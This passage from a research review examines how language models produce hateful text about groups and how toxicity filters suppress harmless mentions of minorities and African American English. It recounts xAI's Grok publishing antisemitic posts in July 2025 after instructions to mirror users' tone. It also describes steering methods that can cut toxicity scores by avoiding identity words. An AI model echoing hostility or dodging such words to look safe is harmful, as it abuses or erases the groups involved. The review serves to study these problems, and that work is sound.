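| SEA-LION | 0.3 → 8.8 | 0.9 → 61.5 | 1.0 → 39.7 | 0.1 → 58.4 |
| SeaLLM | 2.9 → 2.3 | 7.5 → 11.0 | 1.2 → 2.7 | 14.6 → 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 10.5 | 9.7 → 10.6 | 7.9 → 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 → 3.7 | 1.6 → 14.3 | 1.9 → 12.7 | 4.0 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0 → 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.5 |

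Without examples of the wanted behaviour, most models rarely wrote a hateful reply, even though the dialogue contained a hateful statement about a group. Two examples raised SEA-LION's rate of hateful replies in Tamil from 0.1 to 58.4 per cent, although the model is specifically adapted to Southeast Asian languages. GPT-4o mini's rate hardly changed. How easily a model produces hostile text therefore depends greatly on its training.

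The models produced hateful text much more often when Hu and colleagues told them to turn a hateful statement into an engaging tweet with the same meaning. Without any examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B produced a hateful tweet 33 per cent of the time in English and 75 per cent in Chinese. GPT-4o mini did so 1.5 per cent of the time in English and 45 per cent in Tamil. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to label which outputs were hateful, including its own, but found its labels mostly agreed with people's.

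In a third test, the researchers looked for differences between groups by removing the group's name from hateful statements and having the model fill the gap from a list of fifteen groups or choose "I am not sure". Mistral chose an ethnic group for 91 to 99 per cent of the statements in Singlish (Singapore's variety of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, but for only 18 per cent of those in English. Such a uniform preference may only reflect an option's position in the list. For Tamil statements, GPT-4o mini chose a gender or sexual orientation 40 per cent of the time and a disability 23 per cent.

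These choices are hard to interpret as hostility. Someone who knows the usual stereotypes could correctly guess which group a hateful sentence was about and still find the sentence repellent. Declining to answer is safer, and the test rewards it, but a wrong choice doesn't show that the model would write hatred about that group unprompted.

### When the target is a majority

Majority groups are sometimes the targets too. In the Singapore test, when the options covered only ethnic groups, Llama-3.1-8B and SeaLLM often chose Chinese people, who make up about three quarters of Singapore's citizens and permanent residents, to complete the hateful statements. SEA-LION more often chose Indians, a minority there.

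Chinese people are the majority in Singapore, but they are one of the 13 minority groups in *ToxiGen*, which takes an American point of view. A model trained on text from many countries has probably learned from both American and Singaporean insults about them, and it may use both in either country. So even where a group is the majority, the model's associations with it may come from another society.

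An average for all minority terms can hide cases in which a majority term draws worse output. GPT-2 portrayed men worse than women in text about reputations, although "man" is on the majority list. In BERTweet's five most likely completions, "nonqueer" had the highest rate of hurtful words, at 21 per cent. That word is rare and contains "queer", so the result may have little to do with straight people.

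GPT-2 portrayed Black and gay people worse in both kinds of text, so it would be wrong to conclude that the risks are equal. Most of the other studies left out majority groups or didn't publish separate results for them, so they can't show how much more hostile the output is when a prompt names a minority group.

### Ordinary prompts and newer base models

Toxic continuations of the original GPT-2 prompts have become rare. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ran each of the first 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* 100 times through Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, two small open models. Most prompts never led to toxic text. Overall, 0.6 per cent of OLMo's outputs were toxic, although about a fifth of the prompts in the full dataset are themselves toxic.

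Goethals and colleagues attribute the low rates of toxic output to safety training done after pretraining, but the versions they name are base models, which haven't had it. Cleaner training text is a likelier reason. The fall in toxicity since 2020 is also hard to measure, because Goethals and colleagues used a different classifier from Gehman and colleagues. A model that rarely writes toxic text after a half-sentence from the web may still write it after a list of hateful examples.

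In the published examples, the prompts that led to toxic text were about American politics. One that described "a band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with Llama but only 3 with OLMo. An unfinished sentence about what Hillary might be did so in 19 of 100 runs with each model. Politicians' names can evidently lead to toxic text even when the prompt doesn't mention a minority.

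To find out which words were responsible for toxic output, the researchers replaced words with underscores and ran the prompts again. One prompt described a call by the news site Breitbart, under Steve Bannon, to fly the Confederate flag. Replacing either "Bannon" or "Under" reduced Llama's toxic continuations from 9 in 100 to none. Applying this method only to identity words would test their effect directly, but hiding any part of a sentence can change how a model continues it, so a fall after hiding "gay" wouldn't prove that the word had caused the hostility. Replacing it with another identity word, as well as hiding it, would give a fairer test.

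### Grok's posts in July 2025

The best-known recent case of a deployed chatbot writing hateful text about a group also involved copying an attitude. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a Jewish-sounding surname as a sign of hatred towards White people.

xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for about 16 hours. According to the company, the update made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Its instructions had told it to reflect the tone of a post in its reply and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

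If that account is right, the cause resembles the hateful lists given to GPT-3 and the hateful dialogues given to SEA-LION. Grok had already been answering posts that contained Jewish names and words before the update. No published experiment has tested the company's explanation, and one incident can't show how often chatbots do this. But it suggests testing chatbots with hostile conversations about a group, since a test that only names the group in a neutral question could miss the problem.

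## What toxicity filters do to minority mentions

Toxicity filters make language models less toxic, but also worse at handling text about minorities and text in African American English. Researchers have found side effects whether developers filter the training data, change the model or the way it picks words, or screen the finished output. Most of their evidence is about how well a filtered model predicts text about minorities. They have rarely measured how often a word like "gay" still appears in what the model writes.

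### Pages missing from the training data

The best-documented case is C4, a collection of web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train models such as T5. Its makers removed every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, which was compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8 per cent) but 21 per cent of the text, so the removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Longer pages are more likely to contain a banned word, whatever their topic.

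The blocklist used to filter C4 removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. These labels are rough, because a program trained on tweets guessed the dialect of each page. The list doesn't account for most of the shortage of African American English in C4. Such pages made up 0.07 per cent of the finished collection, and the removal rate implies they would have made up only about 0.11 per cent without the list.

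For identity mentions, Dodge and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

A score of zero means that pages with the word were removed at the average rate. "Lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual" scored higher than any word for race or ethnicity. "Heterosexual" is a majority term, so the list seems to have filtered out pages about sex as much as pages about minorities. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages, however, were the kind of text the list was meant to remove.

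Later work suggests that toxicity filters are only part of the problem. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), word lists and classifiers affected mentions of women more than mentions of any other group, but the classifiers removed less than 1 per cent of sentences. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which describes a dataset of queer slang, tested whether a small model's success at predicting each slang term was related to the scores that two filters gave to sentences containing it. It was related to the scores for writing quality but not significantly to those for toxicity, which suggests that quality filters can also remove a minority's vocabulary from the data.

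### Five ways to make GPT-2 less toxic

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so Gehman and colleagues tried five cheaper methods on GPT-2:

- **Further training:** they trained the model on more web documents, using only non-toxic ones.
- **Labels:** they trained it on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic marker before each prompt.
- **Vocabulary shift:** they raised the score of every token associated with non-toxic text.
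- **Word ban:** they set the probability of words on a list to zero, using the same list that had shaped C4.
- **Steering by a classifier:** in a method called PPLM, a small classifier estimates toxicity from the model's internal state. At each step, the program adjusts that state to lower the estimate.

The table shows how often at least one continuation of a prompt scored 0.5 or higher on Perspective API.

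| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Further training | 59% | 23% |
| Labels | 84% | 44% |
| Vocabulary shift | 80% | 39% |
| Word ban | 81% | 43% |
| Steering by a classifier | 49% | 17% |

Banning words achieved little, probably because a sentence can be toxic without containing any word on the list. PPLM's lead over further training is doubtful. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which left fewer chances for a toxic one. If the draws were independent, a 17 per cent chance of at least one toxic continuation in 10 draws would correspond to 37 per cent in 25. Continuations of the same prompt resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but further training may well have been the better method.

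Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering with Perspective API could remove text by African American authors. They didn't test how their five methods affected such text or identity mentions.

### Harder to predict, and harder to stay on topic

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, ran that test on a larger version of GPT-2. They used further training, PPLM, a method called GeDi that steers the model with a second, smaller one, and an output filter that generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic. To measure the damage, they used perplexity:

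perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens in a text and p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. If perplexity doubles, the geometric mean of these probabilities halves.

They collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing at least one of 26 words: "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "transgender", "trans", "queer", "LGBT", "LGBTQ", "homosexual", "non-binary", "blacks", "Mexican", "Latino", "Latina", "Latinx", "Jew", "Arab" and "Muslim", plus eight plurals. They also used tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in White-aligned English.

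With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3 on the tweets with minority mentions and 2.1 on the non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English. The two sets of tweets are also about different subjects, which weakens the comparison. The word list has no majority terms, so the test can't show whether perplexity would have risen as much on tweets mentioning straight or Christian people. On the other hand, the researchers had discarded tweets that Perspective API rated as toxic. These probably included some harmless tweets that were misclassified, which a filter would be most likely to damage.

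The paired tweets give a cleaner result for dialect because both versions have the same content. Unfiltered GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African American English version as on the other version, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened GeDi. It is hard to tell from this ratio what a user would experience, since a method can produce one this large by giving almost no probability to a few tokens.

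Human raters noticed the difference too. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English, had the filtered models add 30 tokens to each, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with text from ordinary GPT-2. The filtered models' text was less toxic. But more than 80 per cent of the raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and for prompts in African American English, every filtering method stayed on topic less well than GPT-2. Raters preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones.

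No one rated continuations of the tweets with minority mentions, so the study didn't observe whether filtered models change the subject when a prompt mentions gay people or Muslims. They probably do, based on the perplexity scores and the results for dialect.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern after filtering the training data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained others after removing documents above a chosen Perspective API score. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the documents, and the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 44 to 17 per cent.

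The researchers measured the effect of filtering by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. On Wikipedia sentences, the original model had nearly the same loss for text about female actors (3.414) as for text about male actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Loss also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans. The researchers tested all the models on the same sentences, so these results are better evidence about identity than a comparison of unrelated tweets. They published the increases only as a chart.

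They found the word "gay" in 4.1 per cent of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2 per cent of those from the most strictly filtered model. The share rose because filtering removed many of the other high-scoring continuations, so the rise doesn't mean that filtering made the model write "gay" more often. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32 per cent to be harmless, 34 per cent toxic and the rest unclear.

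The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of all the original model's continuations. Welbl and colleagues don't report the share for the filtered model, so we can't tell from this measure whether filtering reduced identity mentions.

### How a filter comes to avoid a word

All these methods depend on some signal of what counts as toxic. If that signal mislabels identity words as abuse, as toxicity classifiers often do, a model can score as less toxic by avoiding those words.

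DExperts, another steering method, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, replicated it with the smallest GPT-2. It uses two extra copies of the model, an "expert" trained further on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained further on toxic ones. The probability of each token becomes

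P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × ( P_expert(token) / P_anti(token) )^α

where α sets the strength of the steering. The replication used 1.5.

Suppose the two extra models had learned nothing except how common each word is in their comments, and that those comments resembled the Wikipedia ones described earlier. "Gay" was 12.8 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so steering would divide its probability by 12.8 to the power of 1.5, or about 46. For "white", with a ratio of 1.3, it would divide by only 1.5. Applying these factors to the invented rates used earlier, where both words had a carry-over of 10 points, gives roughly this:

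| | Minority word | Majority word |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with the word in the prompt | 11% → 0.24% | 15% → 10% |
| Rate without it | 1% → 0.02% | 5% → 3.4% |
| Carry-over | 10 → 0.2 points | 10 → 7 points |

The minority word now almost never appears in the output, even after prompts that contain it. A researcher who looked only at carry-over might conclude that the model no longer focuses too much on minorities. The ratio between the two rates for the minority word is still 11, so a study that reported only ratios would show no change. The toxicity score would also fall, partly because the output contains fewer of the words whose toxicity the classifier overestimates.

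Real expert models take context into account, so they would probably suppress "gay" less in a wedding announcement than in an insult. The example shows the direction of the error but exaggerates its size.

Screening the output can have the same effect without changing any probability inside the model. For example, a prompt might be so closely tied to gay life that 80 per cent of its continuations contain "gay". If a classifier scores all of these as more toxic than the rest, a filter that picks the least toxic of ten continuations will return one with "gay" only when all ten contain it, which happens about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The rest of the time, the user gets a fluent reply that is off the subject.

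Perplexity and loss can miss this kind of damage. Take a filter that rejects unwanted texts but lets each through with some small probability ε, so that the program can't run forever. Welbl and colleagues prove that such a filter never raises the loss per token of a text with n tokens by more than

−(1/n) × ln ε

A filter could block nearly every article about women while hardly changing the average loss on those articles. It divides the probability of a whole text by at most 1/ε, and the average spreads this penalty over all the text's tokens. If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 500 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.04. A large increase in loss is therefore evidence of harm, but a small one does not prove that the filter is safe. Only counting words in sampled text would show whether it is.

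### Newer methods, same missing count

In the replication of DExperts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2 per cent to zero on web prompts, but 1.5 per cent of continuations were still toxic on prompts from *ToxiGen*. Surana and colleagues interpret this as a weakness against implicit hate, but they didn't run unsteered GPT-2 on the same prompts, so it isn't clear how much DExperts helped there. Perspective API may also have missed some implicit hate.

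They measured toxicity and speed, but not the loss of identity mentions. Their steered model also had a repetition penalty, which can reduce carry-over by itself. The settings listed for ordinary GPT-2 don't include this penalty.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, change the model's internal state more selectively. At each step, that state is a long list of numbers, h. Their method finds a few directions in which a change in h most affects the probability of toxic tokens, then removes part of h along those directions:

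h′ = h − βPh

P picks out the part of h that lies along the toxic directions, and β sets how much of it to remove. The method reduced Mistral-7B's average toxicity from 50.4 to 31.4 per cent on a set of especially difficult prompts. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 9.2, and its average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at about 70 per cent. The method had almost no effect in GPT-2 Medium.

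None of these measures counts identity mentions, although the method could easily affect them. To decide which tokens are toxic, the researchers remove each one from a text and check whether a classifier's toxicity score drops. If the classifier overestimates the toxicity of "gay", removing the word lowers the score, and the method labels it toxic. The method could then include the word's direction in what it removes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a risk of suppressing language that is appropriate in context.

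Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, instead select and work on the attention heads that contribute most to toxic text, much as Niu and colleagues selected the heads behind copying. They report up to 5.34 per cent more toxicity reduction than competing methods, with fluent output. Fluency is a poor substitute for counting identity words, since a sentence can leave out a Muslim character's religion and still be fluent.

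A different approach is to rewrite toxic training text while keeping its subject. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) gives an example in which the rewritten sentence still objects to people describing the writer's girlfriend in disrespectful terms. The researchers checked the rewritten text by hand for refusals and stock phrases. Checking for group names would also be useful, because a rewriting model could replace "gay men" with "people", making the text less toxic but also less informative.

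### When a missing word is a harm

A filter that lowers the carry-over of identity words might sometimes improve a reply. A story about a gay baker doesn't have to keep calling him gay, and some people described in the section on chat models felt reduced to their identity.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell the cases apart. It defines erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would have in a better alternative. That alternative must respect what the text is supposed to reflect and do less to reproduce an unjust historical or social pattern. The paper is conceptual and measures no models, so it provides no evidence on how often filters cause erasure.

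Its definition is still useful here because it requires a critic to say what the better text would have been. Suppose an article describes a baker and his husband who are suing a landlord for refusing them a flat because they are gay. A summary that mentions only "two tenants" and "a dispute" leaves out the reason for the lawsuit and repeats an old habit of not mentioning gay couples. A summary of the baker's bread recipe could leave out his husband without erasing anything. Counting the word "gay" would not distinguish the two summaries, so researchers need human judgement as well as counts.

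### What filtering is worth, and what it must keep

The case for filtering is strong, and minorities have a particular interest in it because so much abuse is about them. Human raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues also found the filtered models less toxic, so the gains aren't just an artifact of the classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters' average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned prompts. The remaining gap is too small to be meaningful with 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect. The classifier, however, still scored the filtered model as more toxic after prompts in African American English than after White-aligned ones.

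Filtering can also have modest side effects. Raters found the most strictly filtered model almost as consistent with its prompts as the original (0.90 against 0.92). Xu and colleagues report poor ratings for relevance, but the two results may not conflict. In this case the prompts were ordinary web text instead of tweets in a minority dialect, and the raters judged each continuation separately. An average over prompts that mostly don't mention a minority could hide a serious problem with the few that do.

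As filtering gets stricter, a larger share of what it removes is harmless, because once a model has stopped writing most of its real abuse, most of the texts that still score high are false alarms. Welbl and colleagues found this among continuations that scored above 0.75 after strong filtering. Lowering scores further mainly removes harmless text, and much of it will be about groups for which the classifier overestimates toxicity. Developers would do better to stop earlier or to improve the classifier before filtering further.

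A good filter should also leave the model able to recognise abuse. When Welbl's team built a toxicity classifier on the strictly filtered model, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the original model. The loss is small, but a model needs this skill when a user asks whether a message is a slur or how to respond to one.

These experiments used old base models, so their results may not carry over to chat models. The chat models that Goel and colleagues tested readily mentioned minority identities, so safety training had evidently not taught them to avoid the subject. But the clinician's instructions reduced these mentions, which suggests that a safety measure can have this side effect without a toxicity classifier.

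Anyone proposing a new filter could test whether it removes harmless mentions of minorities by running counterfactual prompts with and without it, then counting identity words and indirect references such as "his husband". Human raters would judge whether each text is hostile and whether it stays on the subject. The filter would pass if hostility falls while friendly and neutral mentions remain about as common as in human continuations of the same prompts.
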